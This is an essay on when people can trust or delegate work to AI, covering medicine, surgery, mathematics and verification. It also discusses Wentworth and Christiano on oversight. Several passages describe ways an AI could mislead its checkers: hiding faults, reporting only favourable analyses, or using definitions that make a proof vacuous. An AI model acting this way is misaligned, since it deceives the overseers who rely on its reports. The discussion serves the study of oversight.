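Most specialised systems cannot explain their results, so the case for them also needs a reason to trust unexplained results. The philosopher Alex John London gave one in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. He pointed to treatments that worked without an explanation, such as lithium, and to the many confident medical explanations that have turned out to be false. A doctor who insists on an explanation may therefore prefer a plausible story to a well-tested result. London thought regulators should instead ask for evidence of accuracy, and should allow each system to do only the tasks it had been tested on.

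Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma made a more general argument in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). It rests on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. We trust our eyesight on these grounds, though most of us could not explain how it works. For a medical algorithm, the evidence of reliability would include formal checks of the software, tests of whether small changes disrupt it, its track record, and the judgement of experts. But Durán and Jongsma add that a doctor may be justified in believing an algorithm's result and still have to work out what to do about it for a particular patient.

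One reply is that a system is reliable only under certain conditions, and relying on it may change them. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of them had learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the records, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have taken away the care that kept those patients alive. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. People noticed the problem because they could read the model's rules and knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

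Someone who defends reliability as a basis for trust can answer that a trial in which the model decided who went home would also have exposed the error. That is correct, but some patients in the trial might have died. Reliability seems a good enough reason to trust the model while conditions match those in the tests, but a person or a machine still has to detect when they change.

### Cases that nobody listed

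The engineer Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks machines are bad at this. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she distinguishes two kinds of reasoning that people use together. In bottom-up reasoning, people build a picture of the world from what their senses detect. In top-down reasoning, they use knowledge and expectation to fill in what their senses miss. For example, a driver on a snowy road sees fragments of a lane marking and infers where the rest of it must be.

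Cummings argues that machine learning provides only the bottom-up half. A vision system learns from thousands of labelled pictures which patterns of lines go with which label, but it has no grasp of causes. It is therefore brittle, meaning it fails when conditions differ slightly from those it learned from. In one experiment, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a vision system misread it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Engineers usually respond by collecting more examples. Cummings doubts this can ever be enough, because each new sensor and kind of weather requires more.

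She ranks the demands of a task in four levels. Uncertainty rises from one level to the next, and with it the need for top-down reasoning. Her examples come from driving, but surgery has close parallels:

| Level | Example from driving | A parallel in surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Keeping the car in its lane | Placing an even row of stitches |
| Rule | Stopping at a stop sign | Clipping a duct before cutting it |
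| Knowledge | Recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves | Working out where a duct runs beneath scar tissue |
| Expertise | Deciding what to do when several signs conflict | Deciding how to go on when the anatomy contradicts the scan |

On her account, a machine can do very well at the level of skill, and good demonstrations may lead people to expect the same at the level of expertise. In one of her cases, a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas collided with a lorry that was backing slowly towards it. The lorry driver had expected the shuttle to give way as a human driver would, but it had no rule for the situation. It also could not reverse, so understanding the lorry driver would not have been enough to get it out of the way.

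Cummings concluded that AI should not run safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. She expected this to hold until AI could reason about context and causes.

### Whether the argument holds for the general models of 2026

Cummings claims that a system without top-down reasoning will fail when uncertainty is high, and that machine learning cannot supply such reasoning. The first claim still looks right. The second was reasonable about the vision systems of 2021, but it is hard to defend about general models now.

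The diagnosis study is evidence against this view. MAI-DxO starts from a few sentences, forms an expectation and decides which finding would prove it wrong. In the transcript that Nori and colleagues published, it first suspected an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease and ordered a cheap blood test for it. When the result was normal, it turned to a much rarer disease and asked for the biopsy. This is top-down reasoning by any ordinary standard. The system cannot simply have remembered the answers, because most of the 56 newest cases appeared after the models had finished training, and the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the whole set. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency patients.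 The proofs of long-open mathematical problems also required long chains of reasoning that no training example contained.

Cummings's argument still partly applies to surgery and flight. Nearly all her examples of failure begin with visual perception, and MAI-DxO did not have to interpret images, because a radiologist had already read the scan and the gatekeeper passed on the findings in words. A surgical system has to interpret camera images and make a decision by itself, and may have only seconds to do it. If it misreads the images, good reasoning afterward does not help.

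Unfamiliar cases also differ in whether anyone has described them before. The journal's patients were unusual, but most of their diseases were in the medical literature, so a model that had read it could recognise them. An emergency in the air may combine several faults in a way nobody has written about. General models may handle such emergencies better than specialised models because they can reason from physics or physiology, but diagnosing a rare disease is only indirect evidence that they can.

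### What the patient would accept

A surgeon also needs to understand people. Suppose a surgeon operating on a singer's thyroid finds that the tumour has grown around the nerve that controls one of her vocal cords. Removing the whole tumour gives the best chance against the cancer but will probably damage her voice. Another patient might accept that without hesitation. The singer is unconscious, so the surgeon has to go by what she said beforehand and what he knows of her life.

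A specialised system could take some of this into account if someone entered her preferences before the operation, such as whether she would accept a blood transfusion or a larger incision. But a form for recording these preferences can cover only the choices its writer foresaw, and the surgeon's judgement of the patient matters most when an unexpected choice comes up.

General models have an advantage here because they were trained on an enormous amount of writing about what people value and fear, but that training does not reveal what a particular patient wants. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes a test in which models had to interpret doctors' indirect requests, use electronic records and deal with simulated patients who expressed themselves unclearly. Even the strongest models were far from reliable, and the interaction was the main difficulty. The test appeared in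 June, and newer models have come out since. MAI-DxO was not built to weigh what patients want. Nori and colleagues note that a practical system would have to consider how invasive and uncomfortable a test is, while theirs counted only the cost in dollars.

### Generality against control

General understanding is useful in an emergency because it lets a system do something nobody planned, but this also makes the system harder to predict. A bone-milling robot has so few possible actions that testers can list most of them, which they cannot do for a system that generates new actions as it runs. A general model that can choose to land an aircraft on a river when both engines fail can also choose to do so when a runway is within reach.

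The machine's makers can restrict its actions, as the software around MAI-DxO does. But the tighter the restrictions, the less the machine can do with its understanding. For example, a model that can choose only from a list of approved manoeuvres may understand that none of them will work but be unable to try anything else.

One option is a mixed arrangement, in which a specialised system does the routine work within its operating limits and a general model, or a person, takes over outside them. This would keep the general model away from the controls most of the time, but it works only if the specialised system can detect when it has left its limits. Simple sensors can detect the departures that engineers anticipated, such as loss of a camera signal or falling blood pressure. Detecting the others takes some of the understanding that the specialised system lacks, so the general model would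 have to monitor the work all the time, and people would have to decide how readily it could interrupt.

How much the emergencies matter depends on how common they are. Suppose one operation in 10,000 produces a crisis in which the patient would die under any specialised system, and a general system would save half of these patients. The general system would then save one life in every 20,000 operations. If its unpredictability caused more than one extra death in every 20,000, patients would be safer with the specialised system. Because ordinary operations far outnumber these crises, even a very small rate of strange decisions could cancel the benefit.

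Records of real emergencies, including pilots' improvised landings, would help to decide between the views. Investigators could ask in each case whether a response written down in advance would have worked. If it nearly always would have, a specialised system with a longer list of responses is probably enough. If many people survived only because someone thought of something new, the case for general understanding is strong.

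The other kind would come from simulators. Examiners could devise emergencies after the general and specialised systems had finished training, mix them with many routine operations or flights, and count the simulated deaths in both. The results would favour general systems if they did better in the emergencies without making more errors in routine work or exceeding their permissions. They would favour specialised systems if the general ones caused as many extra deaths in routine work as they prevented in emergencies. Detecting differences this small would take a very large number of trials.

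## The view that people who delegate must still know the field

Examiners who invent emergencies to test a surgical robot need to know surgery, or they cannot tell which emergencies are realistic and which responses are right. Some writers generalise this and say that people can delegate well only in a field they know. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that people who don't know the field get bad work and do not realise it. Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, think people should keep their knowledge even if the machine's work is better than their own.

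### Wentworth's ignorant client

Some researchers hope that AI will do most of the work of aligning AI. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) compares them to the client in the comic video "The Expert". The client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

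A client who does not know the field cannot ask for the right thing, because she doesn't know what she needs or what is possible. Her instructions may also contradict each other. An honest expert has to guess what she wants and may guess wrong, or the two may wrongly believe they have understood each other. A less honest expert can supply something that looks right and hide its faults.

Someone who doesn't know a field cannot choose a good expert in it. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who pointed out that a company without taste cannot get beautiful products by hiring designers, because it cannot tell from a portfolio which ones are good. The same problem arises in training AI. Developers often have people rate a model's answers and train the model to give answers that score highly. Raters who cannot tell expert reasoning from a confident imitation will reward both.

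Worst of all, the client may not notice that anything has gone wrong. People usually make up for what they don't know by trying something, seeing what fails and fixing it, but trial and error can't help her if she doesn't see the failures.

Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's inner workings and finds no sign of deceit, so their boss trusts the answer. The colleague is right that the model isn't lying, but none of them considers that it hasn't assessed the plan. It has only predicted what text usually follows such a question on the internet. Wentworth had GPT-3 in mind, and this particular mistake is out of date because developers now train models to answer questions, but he always expected the real mistakes to be subtler.

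Better design can prevent some errors. Wentworth repeats a story about an aircraft with identical, side-by-side levers for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots kept retracting the gear as they came in to land, until someone put a rubber wheel on the gear lever. But whoever designs the controls has to know which mistakes to expect, so someone still needs expertise.

Wentworth's preferred remedy is for the client to learn the field, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps. A boss who had thought about how models can mislead people without deceiving them would be more likely to catch the error, though he might still miss it. Wentworth therefore advises people who want AI to solve alignment to study alignment themselves, especially the difficult parts.

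### People buy work they could not do all the time

A reader replied under the essay that this argument would also rule out the intellectual work people successfully hand over all the time. Nobody could design a whole iPhone or airliner alone, yet companies make them. The reader said this works because people can often be confident that work is correct without being able to do it.

Wentworth answered that in most successful cases, the buyer could have done the work, the real purpose is to keep up appearances, or the product is standard, such as a simple will. With standard products, experts can catch one another's mistakes even when customers cannot. He noted that patients are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have at least a vague idea of what should work.

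On the iPhone, he said a leader needs to be able to do any single piece of the non-standard work, but not all of it at once. He guessed that Steve Jobs could do this and Tim Cook could not, and that this is a major reason Apple has not made a comparably important product since. One company's history is weak evidence, since there may be few products as important as the iPhone left to invent.

He also mentioned his uncle, who is in the septic business and hired someone to write an app to track customers. The app is slow and full of bugs. The uncle couldn't tell which developers were competent and couldn't afford to keep hiring them until he found a good one. This supports Wentworth's claim about choosing experts but counts a little against his claim about unnoticed failure, because the uncle did notice that the app was slow.

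A second reader suggested that a buyer's ignorance does not matter if the buyer can judge the finished product and credibly offer a reward, and if somebody is capable of the work. President Kennedy did not need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the moon. Louis XV could have offered a fortune for a smallpox vaccine, but eighteenth-century medicine had no standard way to show that one worked. Wentworth agreed with most of this, but added that people can judge more of a field's results as they understand it better, so expertise and checking are not really alternatives.

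### How far the argument applies to medicine and engineering

The essay is about research on AI much more capable than people. Wentworth thought that by the time anyone had such a system to test, it would probably be too late. Doctors and engineers can usually test a treatment or a part before it goes into general use, so his claim that the client never notices the failure is weaker in these fields.

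Failures can still go unnoticed in ordinary work. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor et al., 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which workers who used GPT-4 did much better on tasks it could handle and much worse on tasks just outside its competence. Most could not tell which tasks were which. Current models can do far more, but their users may be no better at recognising tasks that are slightly too hard for the models.

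The claim about asking for the wrong thing applies fully, because a test measures only what somebody thought to measure. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients on two of the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as patients on a placebo. An AI asked for a drug that steadies the heartbeat could have met that request with one that killed people. Cardiologists had made the mistake despite their expertise, but expertise helped to correct it, because the researchers who ran the trial knew that a steady heartbeat mattered only if patients lived longer.

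Choosing an expert is easier in medicine and aviation because institutions do much of the choosing for the client. Autoland is a standard product in Wentworth's sense, so a passenger's ignorance does no harm as long as the FAA's engineers understood what they were certifying. This works less well for one-off results, such as an operation planned around one patient's tumour. A regulator can approve the system that draws up the plans, but someone at the hospital still has to judge whether this plan suits this patient.

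### Understanding when the machine is better

Wentworth's argument would be much weaker if AI reliably gave people what they needed. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, but not that it shares human values.

They ask the reader to imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They think people should use its vaccines, but nobody could say why the vaccines worked or carry on if the oracle disappeared. In their view, science exists partly to give people a durable, collective understanding of the world. "Collective" means that people can divide the understanding among themselves, provided that together they can check and contest what they rely on. "Durable" means that each generation teaches this ability to the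 next, because an archive of correct results is not enough.

Heidari and Mohseni distinguish three dimensions of understanding:

- **Comprehension:** people can explain the claims, assumptions, methods and limitations.
- **Critical assessment:** people can challenge the claims and reject them when necessary.
- **Capability retention:** the community can still use the necessary skills without depending wholly on one AI system.

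People who hold this view think heavy reliance on AI threatens people's ability to assess results critically and keep their skills more than it threatens their understanding, since people can often follow a result they did not produce.

People who hold this view value understanding for its own sake, and because people who do not understand a technology cannot decide together how to use it. They also value it for a practical reason: it lets people foresee and correct failures. The history of scurvy supports this. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its sailors in the 1790s, and the disease almost vanished from its ships, though nobody knew which part of the treatment mattered. In the 1860s the navy changed to West Indian limes, whose juice contains much less vitamin C. Few people noticed, because steamships had shortened most voyages, but scurvy struck the British Arctic expedition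 of 1875.

### The two-part test

Heidari and Mohseni derive a test for delegation that requires human understanding and human direction. To meet the first requirement, scientists should delegate a task only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so. To meet the second, accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. The public and its institutions set the goals and uses of research, and researchers judge hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

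People would still need to direct the work even if an AI could predict perfectly what they value. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election, where someone who could forecast the result with certainty still could not declare the winner, because the winner's authority comes from the deliberation and the vote. Researchers may adopt an AI's proposal, but a named person must be able to give reasons for it and have real power to reject it.

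Under this test, how much researchers can delegate depends on which parts of the work give them understanding. They can delegate most checks of whether a result can be reproduced, if they already understand the work. They can let AI find and screen papers for a review, because the understanding comes mainly from combining the findings. An ethnographer, who studies people by living and talking with them, cannot hand over the conversations without changing the research. Nobody can see whether a scientist thought about her results before consulting an AI, so Heidari and Mohseni want examiners and reviewers to check whether she can defend those results without it.

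The test also explains why they separate verified findings from understood ones. When a computer checks a formal proof, it establishes that the formal statement follows, given a sound checker, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Even a mathematician who goes through a proof line by line can learn that a theorem is true without learning why. Heidari and Mohseni agree with the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that scientific progress consists in growing understanding, rather than in accumulating knowledge, which would make every correct new result progress. They therefore regard a verified finding as potential progress until people can explain, criticise and build on it.

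Heidari and Mohseni let people use a proof that no scientist could understand, so long as scientists label it honestly and then work on explaining it. This makes the test more permissive than its literal wording, which would forbid scientists to delegate such a proof.

### Whether the replies to objections succeed

The most serious objection is that if AI could find a cure years sooner without human understanding, insisting on understanding would kill people. Heidari and Mohseni answer that doctors may use a treatment once trials show that it works, and that the explanation can come later. They cite anaesthesia and lithium as precedents.

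The answer works for treatments that already exist. The precedents even support Heidari and Mohseni's wider view, because the doctors who used these treatments could assess the effects and had the skill to respond, although they did not understand the mechanism. An anaesthetist who could not explain how ether worked could still see that a patient was breathing too weakly and reduce the dose.

The view is less successful when the demand for understanding slows discovery. Heidari and Mohseni concede that money spent explaining treatments that work can't be spent finding new ones. They would let scientists put understanding aside in exceptional emergencies, but it is hard to say what counts as one. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, so much ordinary medical research might qualify.

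Another objection is that everyone already relies on experts. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe an expert without having the expert's evidence or being able to follow it. Scientists depend on one another in the same way, and one of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors. If such trust is rational, trusting a reliable AI may be rational too.

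Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people trust a human expert, they rely on the understanding of someone whom others can question and hold to account. They argue that if only the AI understands a result, the community's understanding has a gap. They are right about accountability, since an AI has no reputation to lose, although its developers can answer for its claims. Their point about questioning is weaker, because people can also question a general model, at any hour, and it may explain itself more patiently than a busy professor.

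Trust in the explanation should depend on whether anyone else can tell that it is right. A physicist's colleagues have their own training and can often catch her errors. A second AI could catch the first one's errors only if it did not have the same faults. Hardwig's argument therefore justifies a patient's trust in an AI that independent experts have examined. It gives much less support for trusting AI in a world without such experts, because the trust he defended depended on them.

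Heidari and Mohseni also consider the objection that science loses understanding all the time. Few physicists can derive the results behind their instruments, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni respond that this understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists. They add that earlier tools took over single steps, whereas AI can perform the whole cycle of research, including the criticism that would expose its errors.

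People who hold this view compare AI proofs with the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that checked more cases than anyone could survey. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had devised the strategy and could understand the program. An AI may produce a proof whose strategy no one understands.

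This reply shows that AI could cause a new kind of loss, but not that it will. People can study what a machine has produced, as physicists did when they found new ideas in machine-designed gravitational wave detectors. How quickly skills fade when people stop using them is a separate question that needs evidence more than argument.

### The mathematicians' declarations

AI now produces results faster in mathematics than in any other field, and many mathematicians have insisted that the purpose of mathematics is understanding. A conference at Leiden University in September 2025 led to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Its 16 authors say that a proof should give certainty and show why its conclusion is true. They warn that researchers may start choosing questions because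 machines can handle them, and that automation may permanently destroy some of the broader understanding of the field. They want human authors to remain solely responsible for the correctness of published work.

On September 8, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of AI agents worked on it for 88 hours (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). Three days later, 25 Fields medallists made a sharper protest in their open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) published on his blog.

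The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. AI can now supply the solution without the insight, and companies can announce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them. The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that AI's ideas will never become fully part of mathematics unless mathematicians willingly take them up and pass them on.

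Not every mathematician agrees. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) accepts that the field faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he attempted Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11, he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials. But he says mathematicians differ in temperament. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he does not want to tell the problem-solvers that they are wrong. Ntampaka and colleagues similarly recommend no single AI policy for all astronomy research groups, because some care most about training scientists and others about results.

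Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, disagrees more strongly in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but says what counts as understanding changes. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, already runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He thinks a community of mathematicians could likewise interpret an AI's work together. This fits Heidari and Mohseni's collective standard quite well, provided the community keeps up with the AI.

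The medallists' letter is good evidence of what leading mathematicians value, but an engineer who wants a correct answer may not share those values. The Leiden Declaration's claim that people need expert knowledge even to use mathematics matters more for delegation. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) similarly argues that outsiders cannot simply tell mathematicians what they want to know and take away the answer, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. Wentworth's client has the same problem, though in mathematics machines can check the answers.

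Suppose an AI proves that a flight controller will keep an aircraft stable, assuming that the sensors report without delay. The proof may be flawless and the aircraft may still crash, because real sensors do have delays. To prevent this, the engineer has to know what the proof assumes and enough about her aircraft to see that the assumption is false, but she does not have to follow the proof itself.

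## Can people check work they could not have done?

The engineer with the flight controller can rely on a proof that she could never have found, because a computer can check it. Most people who delegate have weaker evidence that the work is correct. How safely they can delegate work they could not do themselves depends on how much easier it is to check than to produce.

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, as factoring shows. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try dividing it by each prime number in order, and would succeed on the 23rd, which is 83. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses the example of two primes with 1,000 digits each. A computer can confirm the right pair in a split second, but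 finding the pair from the product is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difficulty.

The check is easy because the question is exact and the two factors are all the evidence anyone needs. The person checking does not have to trust whoever found the factors or know how they were found. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that answering some of these questions is far harder than checking the evidence for a "yes", although nobody has proved it.

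### What makes checking hard

People often can't write down exactly what they want. Doctors could easily measure whether a drug steadied heart attack patients' heartbeats, but their goal was to help the patients live longer. A surgeon's goal is even vaguer, since it includes what the particular patient would accept.

Some faults are so rare that ordinary testing misses them. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. Intel's tests had missed the error, which affected about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers. Other faults take years to appear. US regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it five years later, after a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Wentworth notes that anyone can sit on a chair to see whether it holds, but that his own neck gets sore only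 after hours at a desk, and he then has to work out that the position of the chair and screen is the cause.

Checking is also hard when the producer chooses what the checker sees. Suppose a system runs 20 independent analyses of a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of looking positive by luck. The chance that at least one looks positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the system reports only a positive result, a statistician may find no mistake in the report, because the evidence against the drug is in the analyses she never sees.

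### Wentworth and Christiano on verification

Wentworth has argued that checking a solution is not generally easier than producing one. He thinks people get the opposite idea from problems in NP, but those are by definition the problems with easily checked solutions, so the reasoning is close to circular. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can do this, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

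Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of models on human ratings, replied that the idea that work is easier to check than to do comes from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Nobody has to be able to judge every possible program, because a customer who can't follow the one she receives can send it back and ask for one she can.

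Wentworth answered that reviewing looks easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he thinks, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. He expects checking to be hardest when someone is trying to fool the checker, and says it is easier to write secure software than to verify that software is secure. Christiano agreed about arbitrary software, but he thinks delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching each fault. A second AI can search for faults, and people then need to confirm only those it reports. After looking at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, he thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

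This did not persuade Wentworth, who argued that people do not notice faults that are too subtle for them, so seeing few faults is weak evidence that few exist. Christiano replied that people can look for faults that take ten or a hundred hours to recognise, and that in software someone can settle the matter by carrying out the attack. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that Christiano regards verifying solutions as generally easy. A reader objected that this overstates Christiano's view, because he thinks it is hard, for example, to tell whether someone is good at their job.

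The two men are partly defending different claims. One example is enough to prove that a program has a fault, and people can usually confirm an example. To prove that the program has no fault, someone has to rule out a failure on every possible input. Patients and passengers need assurance that there is no serious fault. An AI that looks for faults and reports none gives them that assurance only if it would have found a serious fault had there been one. People therefore need evidence of how well the AI finds faults, and they could get some by planting known faults and counting how many it reports.

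### What Lean checked in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A formal proof can rule out every exception at once and still be easy to check. The best example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and released it on November 20, 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

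Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean uses two programs to check a proof. A large program, the elaborator, translates what a person or an AI has written, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks each step in that language. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, add them, and rewrite the sum as 2(m + n). The kernel confirms that each line follows from the rules of logic and arithmetic. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone finds it interesting.

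The community could certify the long Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis quickly because a kernel repeats the same simple operations, and many processors can share the work. Human referees have to follow an argument, which is slow, and they get tired. When Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, twelve referees spent four years on it and declared themselves 99% certain. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors on the day of its release. One independent checker, nanoda, checked the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Dozens of people also compiled the code themselves.

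Having one computer program check another's work is less circular than it may look, because programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages. Lean has had bugs, but a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The con-leche checker also comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The community ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute any code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

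### What people still had to read

People did not have to read the 17 million lines, but they did have to read the statement of the theorem. In Lean it takes up a single line, which in ordinary notation is roughly this:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

A reader also has to know how Lean defines each term. For example, the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. The definition therefore assigns it a value at 1, and the statement excludes that point. A mistake in such a detail could make the Lean version of a famous problem easy.

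In this case the people claiming the proof had not written the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Experts had vetted the statement, and two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in the library, so the people claiming the proof had no control over what counted as success.

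The risk is greater when an AI also writes the definitions. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) suggested asking whether the AI behind a large project exploited a bug in Lean, and whether a faulty definition makes the theorem mean something other than it seems to. For example, an AI could prove that every "approved" bridge design in some collection can carry its load, but define "approved" so strictly that no design qualifies. The proof would be valid, but an engineer would learn nothing about whether any of the designs can carry its load.

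People also have to read more when the subject is more complex. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct describes using Claude to translate a paper's arguments into Lean. Most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. The company notes that a theorem may need only a few lines to state, whereas a full cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand. A formal description of safe surgery would be far longer, and it may not be possible to write one.

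### What the certificate leaves unexplained

For some purposes, people need only the certificate. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but mathematicians could prove that it was always right only by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge proved that form too, so a programmer can now rely on Miller's test without knowing anything about the proof.

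Mathematicians want an explanation as well as a verified proof. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the Lean code. The proof was verified even though he could not yet explain all of it. On November 25 it still lacked a complete human explanation, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), though Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft to help colleagues follow the methods. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026)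 reports.

Formal checking can help people towards an explanation. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem of his that he had doubts about. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze called the software "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle" of the argument. How much it helps depends on how the code is written. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) distinguishes code that sets out every idea for people to read from code written only to verify the final statement, and argues that mathematics will be better off with readable code.

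### A proof, a bridge, a drug and an operation

Checking work in engineering or medicine requires finding out how something behaves in the world, which is never necessary when checking a proof. The table compares a proof with three other kinds of work that people might delegate.

| Product | What the check consists of | How long it takes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A kernel checks every step, and people read the statement and definitions | Minutes to days for the computer, and longer for people if the statement is long | A statement that does not mean what its readers think |
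| Chip or bridge design | Engineers simulate the design, then measure a prototype chip or load the finished bridge | Days to months, plus the time to build it | Conditions that nobody simulated, and wear over decades |
| Drug candidate | Researchers test it in the laboratory and in animals, then in trials with patients | Usually several years | Rare or late side effects, and effects on patients unlike those in the trials |
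| Surgical plan | A surgeon compares it with the scans and the patient's history, and may rehearse it on a model | Minutes to hours, though the outcome may take years to appear | Anatomy that the scans do not show, and whether another plan would have been better |

London's Millennium Bridge shows how a design can pass its checks and still go wrong. On the day it opened in June 2000, crowds of pedestrians made the footbridge sway sideways. People adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. The engineers had correctly calculated that the bridge could carry its load, but the standards of the time did not require them to allow for this effect. A machine-checked proof that the bridge met those standards would not have prevented the problem. Measurements helped the engineers fix it by adding dampers, and they reopened the bridge in 2002.

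Of the checks in the table, the check on the surgical plan is the weakest, and only some proofs can be checked faster. A surgeon can spot an obvious mistake in the plan, but she cannot try it on the patient first. For less obvious mistakes, she depends on the system's track record. Trials of many such plans would make that record more informative.

### Experiments with weaker judges

People cannot check some AI work unaided, so researchers have tested whether AI can help them. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, describes the basic idea in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He would struggle to find every subtle bug in a large program, but he can much more easily tell whether a possible bug is real once a model has pointed it out.

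In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticise code, partly with bugs that people had inserted. The model caught more bugs than people paid to review code. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its criticism to a person's in 63% of cases. However, it reported some bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports.

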